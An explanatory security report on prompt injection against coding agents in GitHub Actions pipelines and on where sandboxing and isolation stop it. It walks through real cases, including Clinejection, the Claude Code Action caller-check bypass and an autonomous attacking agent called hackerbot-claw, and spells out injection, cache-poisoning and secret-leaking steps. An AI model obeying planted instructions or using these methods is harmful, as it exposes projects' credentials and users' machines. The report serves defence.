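# Where sandboxing and isolation interrupt prompt-injection attacks on coding agents in CI/CD pipelines

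## What is a coding agent in a CI/CD pipeline, and what can it reach?

A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline automatically builds, tests and releases software whenever something happens in the project's repository, the shared store of its files and their history. A coding agent is a language model that does software tasks using tools to read files, run commands and call services. Many projects now run coding agents unattended in their pipelines to sort bug reports, review proposed changes or repair failing tests.

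In a public project, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request) or a pull request (a proposal to merge a set of changes). The agent reads that text on a machine that often also holds the credentials the project uses to change its code and publish releases. An attacker who gets the agent to follow instructions planted in an issue may therefore reach those credentials without having access to the repository. Sandboxing and isolation limit what a misled agent can reach. How well they do so depends on how the pipeline works, and most of the documented attacks concern GitHub Actions, the CI/CD service of the code-hosting company GitHub.

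### One run on GitHub Actions

In a project that tests every pull request, a maintainer has written a workflow, a file in the repository that lists which jobs run on which event and with which permissions. When a contributor opens a pull request, GitHub records an event and starts a run of each workflow that names that event as its trigger. Each job in the workflow gets a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, which runs the job's steps in order. A step is either a script or an "action", a reusable package that someone else may have written. The first step is typically an action called checkout, which copies the repository's files onto the runner. Later steps install libraries and run the tests. The run leaves a pass or fail mark on the pull request, a log and perhaps some saved files.

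Steps in the same job share a runner, according to GitHub's introduction to the platform, so they also share its disk and environment. Each step can read what earlier steps leave there. A second job starts on a fresh machine and receives only what the first job passes to it and what it fetches from a shared cache. Projects that host their own runners lose some of this protection if they reuse a machine between runs.

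The event also carries the issue's title and body, the text of a comment, and the author's name. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) describes how a workflow's author can use a short expression to insert these fields into a script, a variable or an agent's prompt. A stranger's text usually enters a privileged run this way.

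### What the runner holds

GitHub creates a token, the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, at the start of every job, and the job's steps can use it to call GitHub. According to GitHub's documentation, the token works only for the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job finishes. The workflow's permissions determine what the token can do. A token with write permission only for issues can be used to comment and apply labels, but changing code requires write permission for the repository's contents.

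Maintainers store encrypted secrets for a repository, an organisation or a deployment environment, and a workflow passes the ones it needs into a job, commonly as environment variables. Microsoft's threat-intelligence team says a runner may receive secrets such as cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and third-party API keys. Many of these stay valid until somebody replaces them, so a thief can keep using them after the runner is gone.

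An agent adds one more secret, the model provider's key. The model usually runs on the provider's servers, and something on the runner has to authenticate each request, so the key is usually present even when the task needs no other stored secret. A thief can use it to run up charges.

Some jobs also have permission to request a new cloud credential while they run. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* (OIDC) describes the exchange. The project tells its cloud provider which workflows to trust. When a job runs, one of its steps asks GitHub for a signed identity token, which records facts such as the repository, branch, workflow and triggering event. The step sends this token to the cloud provider, which checks those facts against the project's conditions and returns an access token that lasts only for the job. This improves security because the repository's secrets don't need to include a long-lived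 cloud password. But any step in the job can make the request, so an agent hijacked inside the job could potentially make it too, and the cloud provider would receive the same workflow identity as in a legitimate request.

### Forks and triggers

An outside contributor is anyone who can open an issue or pull request but has no write access to the repository. Outside contributors usually propose changes from a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account. The ordinary trigger for pull requests, `pull_request`, runs the workflow file from the merged version of the proposal, so the contributor controls even the instructions for the run. For that reason, according to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, the platform gives these runs a read-only token, withholds other secrets and applies approval policies to prevent abuse of computing time. The contributor's code therefore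 runs on a machine that holds little worth stealing.

That arrangement is awkward for chores such as labelling pull requests, which need write access, so GitHub built a second trigger, `pull_request_target`. It takes the workflow file from the repository's default branch, the project's main line of code, rather than from the pull request. Because only code that the maintainers have accepted runs, GitHub grants the workflow secrets and a token that can write. GitHub made the default branch the source in every case from December 8, 2025, so that an old, vulnerable copy of a workflow on another branch could no longer run (*Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025).

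| Event | Who can cause it in a public repository | Repository token | Stored secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` from a fork | Anyone | Read-only | Withheld |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone | Can have write access | Available to the workflow |
| `issues`, `issue_comment` | Anyone, unless the project restricts it | Can have write access | Available to the workflow |
| `push` | People with write access | Can have write access | Available to the workflow |

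`pull_request_target` is safe only if the workflow never runs the contributor's files. Developers often choose this trigger because they want to test a contribution with access to secrets, so they add steps that fetch and run the fork's code. Security researchers call the result a "pwn request". Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, connect two sets of malicious releases on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, to workflows with this trigger. The first came from the compromise of Ultralytics in December 2024, and the second hit LiteLLM and Telnyx in March 2026, after attackers had compromised Trivy, a tool both packages depended on. In April 2026, an attacker got a release of the package elementary-data published by posting a comment, because a workflow inserted comment text directly into a script. As Fiedler and Larson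 describe them, none of these attacks needed a coding agent in the pipeline.

In June 2026, GitHub released a version of the checkout action that by default blocks the common ways of fetching fork code under `pull_request_target` (GitHub, 2026). GitHub was also due to block the trigger itself in public repositories from December 2, unless a project's policy explicitly allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Private repositories keep the old behaviour.

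The default block does not cover issues and comments. GitHub's *Compromised runners* warns that runs started by them, unlike runs started by a fork's `pull_request`, may expose secrets or a token with write permission. An organisation can also close this route with the policies GitHub (2026) introduced in June to control which people and events may start a workflow, but an agent meant to answer strangers' bug reports would then no longer answer them.

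The fork rule also normally prevents a reviewing agent from calling its model, because the model provider's key is a stored secret and a `pull_request` run from a fork does not receive it. A maintainer who wants every outside contribution reviewed automatically therefore has a strong reason to switch to `pull_request_target`. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) made this change to Google's workflow when they tested attacks on live workflows for *GitInject*, and they describe the trigger as the natural choice for repositories that want such reviews. The original safety argument, that only trusted code runs, then no longer holds, because the trusted code now includes an agent whose behaviour depends on what it reads.

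### The model, the harness and the work

A language model on its own produces text. A harness makes it an agent by building its prompt, checking its tool calls and carrying them out. The harness is ordinary software. It sends the model a description of the task. If the reply includes a tool request, such as reading a file, the harness checks the request against its permissions, carries it out on the runner, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model requests no more tools. According to Microsoft, the harness in Anthropic's Claude Code Action also interprets the GitHub event, fetches the text of the issue or pull request, and connects additional tools.

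Wang and colleagues list the work that projects give these agents: issue triage, pull-request review, code changes, test debugging and help with releases. An agent's tools depend on its task. A triage agent may only need to read an issue and choose a label, while a repair agent edits files, runs the test suite and may open a pull request.

One of their examples, simplified from a workflow in OpenAI's repository for its Codex agent, shows that a stranger's text can have effects even when the agent is only asked to suggest labels. In the first job, the agent reads the title and body of a new issue and returns a list of labels. A second job applies them with an ordinary script. The issue's author can try to steer the agent's tools in the first job, and can also try to shape the list, which the second job acts on with whatever permissions it has. Running the two jobs on separate machines doesn't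 stop a manipulated list from reaching the second job, because the workflow is designed to pass the list between them.

These deployments are common. Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's public code in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's. These counts measure adoption better than exposure, because a workflow may be dormant or only maintainers may be able to trigger it. A study by Wang and colleagues comes closer to measuring exposure. It analysed a separate set of 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories and confirmed 496 vulnerabilities that an outsider or low-privilege contributor could exploit under the study's assumptions.

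### When prompt injection becomes dangerous

Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because the maintainer's instructions and the stranger's text reach the model as one sequence of text. A harness can mark which part is which, and developers can train models to respect the marking, but the model still has to interpret both. Because the model interprets language, an ordinary paragraph of English may be enough for an injection, whereas the comment in the elementary-data attack had to be valid input for a command interpreter.

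The text can also be in an agent instruction file, a repository file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that the harness loads as trusted guidance. Isbarov and colleagues classify these files separately from issues and pull request descriptions. If the harness loads such a file from an unmerged pull request, it gives an outsider's text the same trust as the owner's.

Microsoft has observed injection attempts in public repositories that use agents from several vendors. In one attempt, the attacker opened an issue disguised as a feature request on a fork of a large documentation project. The agent, which could search and read files and open pull requests, proposed a change containing malicious code. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork as a testing ground. No boundary separated reading the issue from proposing the change, so the only remaining safeguard was the decision whether to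 merge it. In February 2026, the attack known as Clinejection began with an issue and ended in an unauthorised package release.

Two short formulas describe when an agent's exposure to such text becomes serious. The first is the "lethal trifecta", which the software developer Simon Willison named in 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. In an open-source repository the code is already public, so the private data that matters is mostly credentials. Isbarov and colleagues call the trifecta the precondition for prompt injection attacks, but that is too strong even for their own experiments. Some of these involve judgment manipulation, in which an injection makes a reviewing agent approve or overlook a bad change. This can succeed without any private data leaving, so the trifecta is better read as a test for data theft.

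Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" turns a similar observation into a design rule. In the version Microsoft recommends for workflows, an agent should never combine all three of these capabilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or secrets, and changing state or communicating externally. Including "changing state" matters in a pipeline because it covers cases like the documentation agent. That agent leaked no secret, so it fits the trifecta badly, but it read a stranger's text, had access to the repository and could write a proposal into it.

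A triage agent in a default set-up can easily have all three capabilities, since it reads issues from anyone, runs on a machine that holds the model key and repository token, and can post comments. A project can remove the first by having the agent ignore outsiders, but that defeats the purpose of many of these agents. Otherwise, the project has to keep the secrets away from the agent or restrict what it can send and change. Even an agent that satisfies the rule can be exploited. For example, a malicious pull request can still cause a reviewing agent with no access to secrets or sensitive systems to give a favourable review that a maintainer relies on.

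### Sandboxes and other kinds of isolation

A process sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. It works within one machine and restricts only the programs that run inside the sandbox. In April 2026, for example, Microsoft found that Claude Code Action ran shell commands in a sandbox from which the harness had removed the credentials, but ran its file-reading tool in the harness's own process, outside the sandbox, where the tool could reach the model provider's key. Anthropic blocked that access within a week of the report.

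Isolation is a broader term than sandboxing and covers any separation, by process, container, job or credential, that keeps a compromised part of the system from reaching another. A container gives a group of programs its own view of files, processes and network, though it normally shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. A project can put the agent in one container and the component that holds a key in another. Separate jobs provide stronger isolation because each has its own runner and repository token, so a hijacked agent in one job cannot read the other's memory or disk. It can still influence the other job through outputs, saved files or a shared cache.

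Separation by credential differs from all of these because the limit applies wherever the token is used. A read-only token cannot push a commit, even if an attacker steals it and uses it on another machine. But a tight sandbox does not stop an agent with a write token from misusing that token over a connection the sandbox permits. GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's own system for running agents, therefore puts the agent in a sandbox, limits the network to approved domains, and replaces the agent's direct write access with proposed changes that the system checks before applying them. An ordinary GitHub Actions job has unrestricted network access by default, and its steps can write directly to the repository to the extent its token permits.

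## What stages lead from a malicious issue to a poisoned release?

An attack that starts with a malicious issue can go through seven stages before it reaches a project's users: trigger, injection, tool use, credential access, outward action, spread to other workflows, and release. At each stage the attacker depends on something in the pipeline, such as a tool, a key or a network connection, and a boundary works by removing it. Attackers can skip stages and sometimes go through them in a different order.

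### From the issue to the agent's tools

The trigger is the event that starts the agent's workflow. In many public repositories, an attacker only has to open an issue, and an agent will read their text in a run that has the project's permissions. A project can prevent this by limiting who may start the agent. According to Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, a disclosure from the security company Aikido, the actions for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run by default only for people with write access, but both have a setting that admits everyone. Daelman calls this setting extremely dangerous in Claude Code, because in Aikido's tests an attacker who could trigger such a workflow could almost always leak a privileged repository token. Codex also removes administrator rights on the runner by default, and Daelman considers a Codex workflow vulnerable only if the maintainers have weakened both safeguards.

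Injection succeeds when the attacker's text reaches the model and the model follows it. The attacker can then influence which tools the agent calls and how it uses them. Operating-system limits don't help here, because the agent has to read the issue to do its job. Training makes models harder to fool, but some attempts still succeed. *When an AI agent came knocking* cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which estimates that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection. The figure for the older Sonnet 4.5 is 40.7%. Newer models may do better, but an attacker can open another issue with almost no effort.

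Hamsen and his colleagues at the monitoring company Datadog also advise maintainers to save a stranger's text in a file and tell the agent to read it, instead of inserting the text into the prompt. This may lower the odds of an injection, but it's a weak boundary. Daelman reports that Claude Code workflows leaked tokens even when the agent used its own tools to fetch the malicious text.

The next stage is tool use, which requires the agent to have a tool that is useful to the attacker. An agent that can only apply labels lets the attacker get issues mislabelled, but one that can run shell commands may let the attacker run any program on the runner. The model's judgment then matters much less, because the model doesn't control what a program does after the agent starts it. A project can leave the shell out of the agent's tools or run shell commands in a process sandbox.

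### From the runner to the release

Credential access requires a key or token that the agent's tools, or a program they have started, can read. The attacker can use it to act as the project, even after the run has ended. A project can keep the key in another job or container, or use a credential proxy, a separate component that holds the key and makes authenticated calls for the agent without exposing the key to it. Either way, the separation has to cover every tool, including file-reading tools like the one in Claude Code Action that Microsoft found outside the sandbox.

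An outward action is the point where data leaves the pipeline or the agent writes a change. The attacker needs a network connection that the job permits, or a token that can write. Several boundaries are possible here:

- An egress allowlist, which names the only network destinations a job or process may contact, can block a connection to the attacker's server.
- A read-only token prevents direct changes to the repository.
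- With a staged write, the agent proposes a change as data, and a separate, more privileged job checks it and applies it.

Aikido's test of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, shows that an attacker may only need to open an issue for this stage. Google used the agent to triage issues in Gemini CLI's own repository and had limited its shell tool to printing text and to viewing, editing and commenting on issues. The job also held a model key, a Google Cloud access token and a repository token that could write to issues and pull requests. Aikido copied the set-up to a private repository with test credentials and opened an issue containing hidden instructions. The agent edited the issue to include the model key and the repository token, which anyone could have read if the repository had been public. An egress allowlist would not have prevented this, because a triage agent must be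 able to contact GitHub.

To reach a more privileged workflow, the attacker needs to leave something that workflow will load or run, such as a cached library, a saved build file or a commit. The attacker then gains that workflow's permissions and secrets. The second workflow may have no agent, so an agent's sandbox does nothing to protect it once it loads the altered file. Protecting it requires isolation between the workflows, for example by giving the release workflow its own cache or none.

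At the release stage, the attacker needs either a credential that can publish or control over what the release job builds. If the attack succeeds, the attacker's code runs on users' machines with whatever access those users have. A project can require a person to approve each release and can limit each publishing credential to one package. It can also avoid storing publishing tokens by using trusted publishing, in which the package index accepts releases only from a workflow that the project has named.

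### Attacks that skip stages

An attacker doesn't need to steal a credential if the agent can already make the change the attacker wants. The issue that Microsoft found on the fork of a documentation project worked this way. If somebody had merged the agent's proposed change, the malicious code would have run in readers' browsers and sent their session tokens to the attacker, who could then have posed as the logged-in readers. A credential proxy in the pipeline would not have stopped this, because the attacker didn't need the pipeline's keys. A staged write would have helped only if its check had flagged the added code as malicious.

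Other attacks start at a later stage. In a "pwn request", the workflow runs the contributor's code directly, so the attacker needs neither a prompt injection nor an agent. Once running, the attacker's program needs the same credentials and connections as one started by an agent. Boundaries at the later stages therefore protect against both kinds of attack, unlike better resistance to injection, which helps only when the target is an agent.

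### The Cline incident

The Clinejection attack is the fullest example of the sequence. Cline, an open-source coding agent available as an editor extension or a command-line program, had about five million installations by early 2026. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. According to *Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, any GitHub user could start the workflow, the issue's title went straight into the prompt, and Claude could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

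According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the maintainers had restricted the triage job's repository token so that it could read the code and write to issues but not push changes. Khan found only one secret directly within reach, the key for Anthropic's models. But the triage workflow shared a cache with the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night, so code running in the triage job could replace files that the nightly job would later load. The nightly job held tokens for npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, and for two marketplaces for editor extensions. In this chain, the attacker therefore has to spread to the nightly workflow before stealing those tokens.

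The nightly tokens could also publish production versions. The two marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and the same publisher account owned both the nightly and the production extension. Cline also used one npm package for both kinds of release. Khan notes that the production release workflow did not use the cache. That separation gave little protection while the nightly workflow held tokens that could publish the same releases.

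Khan tested only the beginning of the chain. He used a copy of Cline's repository and his own model key, and changed the workflow slightly to get more detailed logs. In every attempt, Claude followed the instruction in the issue's title and installed a package, whose installation ran code that the model had not inspected. Khan inferred the later stages from Cline's workflow files and from other projects where he had already used the same cache technique. In an update reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he says he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

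He reported the problem to Cline on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. After three more attempts to reach the company, he published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes.

By then somebody else had probably been inside the pipeline. Khan found odd failures in the nightly release runs between January 31 and February 3 that matched the traces left by his own published cache-poisoning tool. On February 10 an anonymous sender told him that they held working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the two marketplaces. On February 17 at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, an unknown person used Cline's npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program.

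How that person got the token is less certain than most retellings suggest. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* says that the attacker found Khan's proof of concept in his test repository and used it against Cline. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the late-January intruder used it. Cline's post-mortem explains how an attacker could have used the workflow, but doesn't identify an issue that carried the injection. The release is certain, and the traces in the nightly runs are good evidence of a poisoned cache. The initial prompt injection is likely, but it is an inference.

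| Stage | What Khan established | What is known of the real attack | Missing boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tested on a copy | Likely, no issue identified | A limit on who could start the agent |
| Injection | Tested on a copy | Likely, no issue identified | No reliable one exists; the title went straight into the prompt |
| Tool use | Tested on a copy | Likely | A tool list without shell access |
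| Spread to other workflows | Inferred from the workflow files | Traces in the nightly runs | A release workflow that loads nothing from a shared cache |
| Credential access | Inferred | Somebody obtained the npm token | Publishing tokens kept away from the job that loaded cached files |
| Outward action | Inferred | The token left the pipeline | An egress allowlist on the nightly job; neither account mentions one |
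| Release | Inferred | Confirmed on February 17 | Nightly tokens that could not publish production versions |

### Why the token still worked

Cline had begun replacing its credentials on February 9, eight days before the unauthorised release. It replaced the tokens for the two marketplaces correctly, but on npm the team deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which listed no active tokens but did not display the exposed one. When Khan passed on the anonymous sender's message, Cline replied on February 11 that it had revoked every earlier token. grith writes that Cline discovered and fixed the mistake that day, but according to Cline, the token kept working until the company revoked it on February 17.

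During those eight days, no boundary in the pipeline could have stopped the attacker, because anyone with a valid npm token can publish to npm directly. The triage agent was gone, the release workflows no longer used the cache, and production releases required a maintainer's approval, but none of these measures prevented direct publishing. Once a credential is stolen, only revocation or expiry can stop its use. Cline now tests whether an old credential has stopped working, and it has switched npm releases to trusted publishing, so there is no long-lived npm token to steal.

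Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The attacker left Cline's own program unchanged but added an instruction that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's machine. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that GitHub's advisory rates the incident as low severity. It adds that the same chain could have delivered a malicious editor extension to millions of developers, many of whose editors install updates automatically.

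Some boundaries did hold. Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors is in another repository with its own publishing credentials, which the vulnerable workflow never exposed. The triage job could not push code, and Cline's audit found no unauthorised commits. Both boundaries relied on separating credentials, so they did not depend on what the model did with the issue's title.

### Evidence that attackers use prompt injection

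The pattern was public before Khan wrote to Cline. Aikido had disclosed PromptPwnd by December 4, 2025, when *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reported on it. Aikido found vulnerable workflows at five or more Fortune 500 companies, and Google fixed the one for Gemini CLI within four days of the report. Daelman calls this the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise a CI/CD pipeline. The workflows were real, but the attack ran on a private copy with test credentials, and Daelman says only some of the affected workflows had a confirmed route to exploitation. PromptPwnd is good evidence that large companies had deployed vulnerable workflows, but it doesn't show that criminals were exploiting them.

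The injection attempts that Microsoft reported in June 2026 come closer to that. In one, the attacker hid the instructions from anyone viewing the issue in a browser, but the model received them in the raw text. The issue on the documentation fork led a hijacked agent to take a real outward action, though probably only as a trial run.

The best-documented attempts on agents in active projects both failed. They came from hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account that described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. In late February and early March 2026, it searched public repositories for weak workflows. On February 27 it opened two issues in the repository for Datadog's monitoring software, where a Claude-based agent assigns new issues to teams. In one, it instructed the agent to label every open issue, and in the other, to add the attacker to the file that lists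 who must review changes. Claude identified both as manipulation and continued the triage. Hamsen and colleagues say that even an attacker who had run code in that job could not have reached sensitive secrets, opened a pull request or changed the repository's code. Nobody tested that claim, because the attack ended at the injection stage.

The other attempt used an agent instruction file. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the account opened a pull request to ambient-code/platform that replaced the project's CLAUDE.md. The review workflow used `pull_request_target` and fetched the fork's files, so the harness loaded the attacker's version as trusted guidance. The new file instructed the agent to alter the project's introductory page, push the change, and post a comment saying the pull request was ready to merge. Claude refused and warned the maintainers. It did the same with a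 second, subtler version that presented the instructions as ordinary review guidelines.

Sharma credits the workflow's tool list as a second line of defence, since it let the agent read pull requests and issues and post comments, but not edit files or push. Those limits would have stopped the first two instructions even if Claude had obeyed them. Only the model's refusal prevented the false approval, a form of judgment manipulation, because the agent was allowed to post comments.

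Hackerbot-claw did much better against workflows where it didn't have to persuade an agent. Datadog Security Labs says the account ran its code in more than half of the repositories it targeted. The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner, where the attack went from trigger to release without any prompt injection. The account used a `pull_request_target` workflow to steal a personal access token, a credential tied to a user account that can be valid for many repositories. Nineteen minutes later it used the token to push a change directly to the repository. Sharma, citing an incident report by Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, writes that the token was also used to delete years of releases and to put a suspicious file into Trivy's extension on a public marketplace.

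Larger campaigns have also worked without agents. Rulestack's *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI* reports that in September 2026 the security company Radware counted 83 issues, pull requests and comments with hidden commands aimed at the pipelines of 61 repositories. The commands were meant for the workflows themselves. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that in a November campaign, attackers used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. Zorz's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes how the attackers' program ran in more than 1,800 of those repositories and collected pipeline secrets and cloud credentials. The program spread using stolen tokens.

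Attackers have so far done most of their documented damage through ordinary workflow flaws, which are still common. Datadog Security Labs found that 38% of organisations have at least one workflow that is open to script injection or has a dangerous trigger. An agent with broad tools gives attackers another way in, even where the workflow has no such flaw. Khan argues that every technique in the Cline chain was already known, but the agent made it easy to enter a pipeline that had previously been reachable only through a code contribution, a compromised maintainer or a badly written workflow.

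In a second hackerbot-claw attack on Datadog, also on February 27, the trigger, the code execution and one outward action all succeeded, but boundaries at the later stages kept the attacker from changing the main branch or a release. The target was a different repository, and its workflow had an ordinary script injection flaw and no agent. The attacker's code ran with a token that could write to the repository, and within about two minutes it had pushed a new branch containing a harmless commit. Datadog's organisation-wide rules require a pull request for any change to the main branch, restrict who can alter release tags, and prevent workflows from creating or approving pull requests. Hamsen and colleagues also found that no critical secrets had been at risk.

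## Which stages are over before a sandbox can act?

The trigger and the injection usually come before a process sandbox has anything to restrict. A sandbox for shell commands takes effect only when the harness starts a command the model requested. By then, the harness has typically loaded its settings and any agent instruction files, and the model has read the attacker's text. The attacker therefore already has a run with the project's permissions and, if the injection worked, an agent that follows the attacker's instructions.

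Until a sandbox can act, the pipeline relies on a check of who may start the agent and on the model's resistance to injection. Neither helps much if the harness itself loads a file the attacker wrote and acts on it.

### Checks on who may start the agent

A caller check looks up the account that caused an event and ends the run unless that account has, for example, write access to the repository. The check can be part of the action that runs the agent, or the workflow's author can write it as a condition on the job. If it works, an outside contributor's issue never starts the agent. Some projects relax the rule by running the agent after a maintainer reads the issue and applies a label.

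In a May 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions that looked AI-assisted, most of them from GitHub's marketplace. They found an explicit caller check in only 21, though 301 of the actions turned out not to use a language model at all. Among the ten most widely used actions, only Anthropic's `claude-code-action` and OpenAI's `codex-action` have a caller check, but these two account for 5,704 of the 7,258 workflow references to those ten. Most workflows that use one of these ten actions therefore have a check available, though the workflow's author can switch it off.

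The researchers wrote a program to find workflows that an outsider could exploit. It traces text from issues, pull requests and comments into a model's prompt, and from the model's answer into later scripts. The program flagged 519 of the 13,392 workflows, and the researchers read all 519 and confirmed the 496 exploitable cases. They did not attack the live repositories, so some confirmed cases might fail in practice, for instance if a secret is missing or the workflow no longer runs. In 429 of the 496, the attacker's text came from an issue's title or body, where GitHub's restrictions on pull requests from forks don't apply.

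Most of the confirmed cases don't involve a coding agent. In 393 of them, the workflow uses GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns text, and the danger comes from a later script that reuses the model's answer. The 103 cases in which a stranger's text reached an agent with tools are a better measure of the risk to coding agents.

The survey's counts for individual actions suggest how much a built-in check matters:

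| Action | Built-in caller check | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Cases as a share of workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `claude-code-action` (Anthropic) | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| `codex-action` (OpenAI) | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| `claude-code-base-action` (Anthropic) | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| `run-gemini-cli` (Google) | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| `ai-inference` (GitHub) | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

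Confirmed cases were about 35 times as common among workflows that use Anthropic's base action, which runs the same agent as the main action but lacks the check. The check probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because developers who want an agent to answer everyone may prefer the simpler action. But other figures in the survey also suggest that the check matters. Of the 881 workflows where outside text could have reached a prompt or script if nothing had stopped it, 362 had a working guard. The action's built-in check protected 335 of these, while only 56 had a condition that the workflow's author had added (some had both).

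Workflow authors also copy official examples. Of the 519 flagged workflows, 93 reused an old version of a GitHub template that GitHub had since corrected. Projects are slow to make repairs even after a warning. Other people had already reported 153 of the 496 confirmed cases, and the projects had not fixed them. Wang and colleagues formally reported 85 of the cases that had not been reported before. By the time they wrote, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

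### The flaw in Anthropic's caller check

Wang and colleagues count a workflow as guarded if its settings keep outsiders from starting the agent, and they leave flaws in an action's own code out of scope. RyotaK (2026), a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, describes such a flaw in *Poisoning Claude Code*. It affects Claude Code Action, the most widely used action in the survey.

The action's default check for write access also let through every GitHub App, a software account with its own permissions, whatever those permissions were. The reasoning was that a repository's administrators choose which apps to install, but anyone can register an app and use it to open issues in public repositories where nobody has installed it. A second check confirmed that a human had caused the event when the action responded to a mention of Claude, but this check didn't run for automated tasks such as triage,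 so any stranger with an app could start the agent through one of those tasks.

RyotaK then carried out the injection with an issue that misled Claude into reading the secrets in the job's environment and writing them into the issue, where anyone could see them. The secrets included the credentials a job uses to request an OIDC identity token from GitHub. Anthropic's servers exchange that identity token for an access token for Anthropic's GitHub App. By default, the access token would let an attacker who could initially only open an issue change the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

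RyotaK's example workflow gave the agent a short list of tools, mostly for reading and updating issues. That list didn't stop the attack, because Claude Code also allowed some reading commands without approval, and the agent could publish what it had read by updating an issue.

Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the repository that holds the action's own source code. An attacker who took over that repository could have put malicious code into the action, and from there into the projects that use it. RyotaK demonstrated the attack only in his own test repositories, and The Hacker News, a security news site, found no public sign that anyone had used this route against a live target. The evidence is strong for every stage up to writing code in a repository, but the spread to downstream projects is inferred from how they load the action.

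RyotaK reported the flaw on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on January 16 by requiring a human caller for automated tasks as well.

On January 17, RyotaK reported a second problem, which attackers could exploit without an app. Anthropic's example workflow for issue triage used the setting that admits everyone, and many projects had copied it. Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky and advised using it only with very limited permissions, such as permission to write to issues. RyotaK objects that even this is too much, because someone who steals a token with that permission can edit or delete other people's issues, and the job also has to hold the key for Anthropic's models. At the time, the action also published a summary of the agent's work on a public page, so a misled agent could leak a secret there without any special permission.

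The power to edit issues exposed a general weakness in caller checks. They establish who caused the event, but the agent reads the issue a little later. An attacker with a stolen token could edit a maintainer's issue in between, and the agent would then read the attacker's words in a run the maintainer had legitimately started. A maintainer's label has the same limit, since the maintainer approved only the text as it stood when they read it. Anthropic's action now ignores issues and comments edited after the trigger.

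Anthropic also turned off the public summary by default and removed secrets from the environment of programs Claude Code starts. RyotaK found ways around some of the early fixes, and the work continued from February to April. Version 1.0.94 of the action contains the fixes. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 on CVSS, a standard severity scale that runs to 10, and paid RyotaK $4,800.

Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports a similar fault in OpenAI's action. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's actions let a workflow's author admit bots, but neither distinguished an app that the project had installed from one that a stranger had registered. Anthropic's action let an author instead admit a single bot by name, but it checked only the name, which a stranger could register if it was free. Wiz also showed that an outsider could make Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating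 dependencies, appear to be the caller. In response, OpenAI added a setting to admit particular bots and stopped trusting Dependabot automatically, and Anthropic clarified its documentation.

According to Wiz, the attack on Anthropic's action works only if the workflow's author has allowed bots to start the agent, but RyotaK's attack didn't need that setting. The difference is probably due to Anthropic's January fix, which required bots to have explicit permission.

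Published advice differs on whether to let strangers use an agent. The Hacker News recommends giving a workflow that allows this no secrets beyond the model key and the repository token, and removing any tool that could send data out. RyotaK advises against letting strangers use the agent at all, even when it has no obvious way to leak data. He says he has reported around 50 vulnerabilities that let an attacker get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. That record is a good reason not to rely on the permission system as the only boundary.

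### The model's own resistance

Even if a stranger can start the agent, the model may recognise the attack and refuse. The success rates in Anthropic's system card would work out at about one in 400 attempts for Claude Opus 4.6 and one in 190 for the older Sonnet 4.5 if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. These low rates for a single issue help explain why a careless attack on a live project often fails.

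Real attempts are not independent, however. An attacker can copy a public workflow, as Khan did with Cline's, revise the text in private until the same model follows it, and send the target only the version that works. According to The Hacker News, RyotaK refined his issue in this way until Claude followed it. Limiting how many issues one account may open would do little against an attacker who has already tested the text elsewhere.

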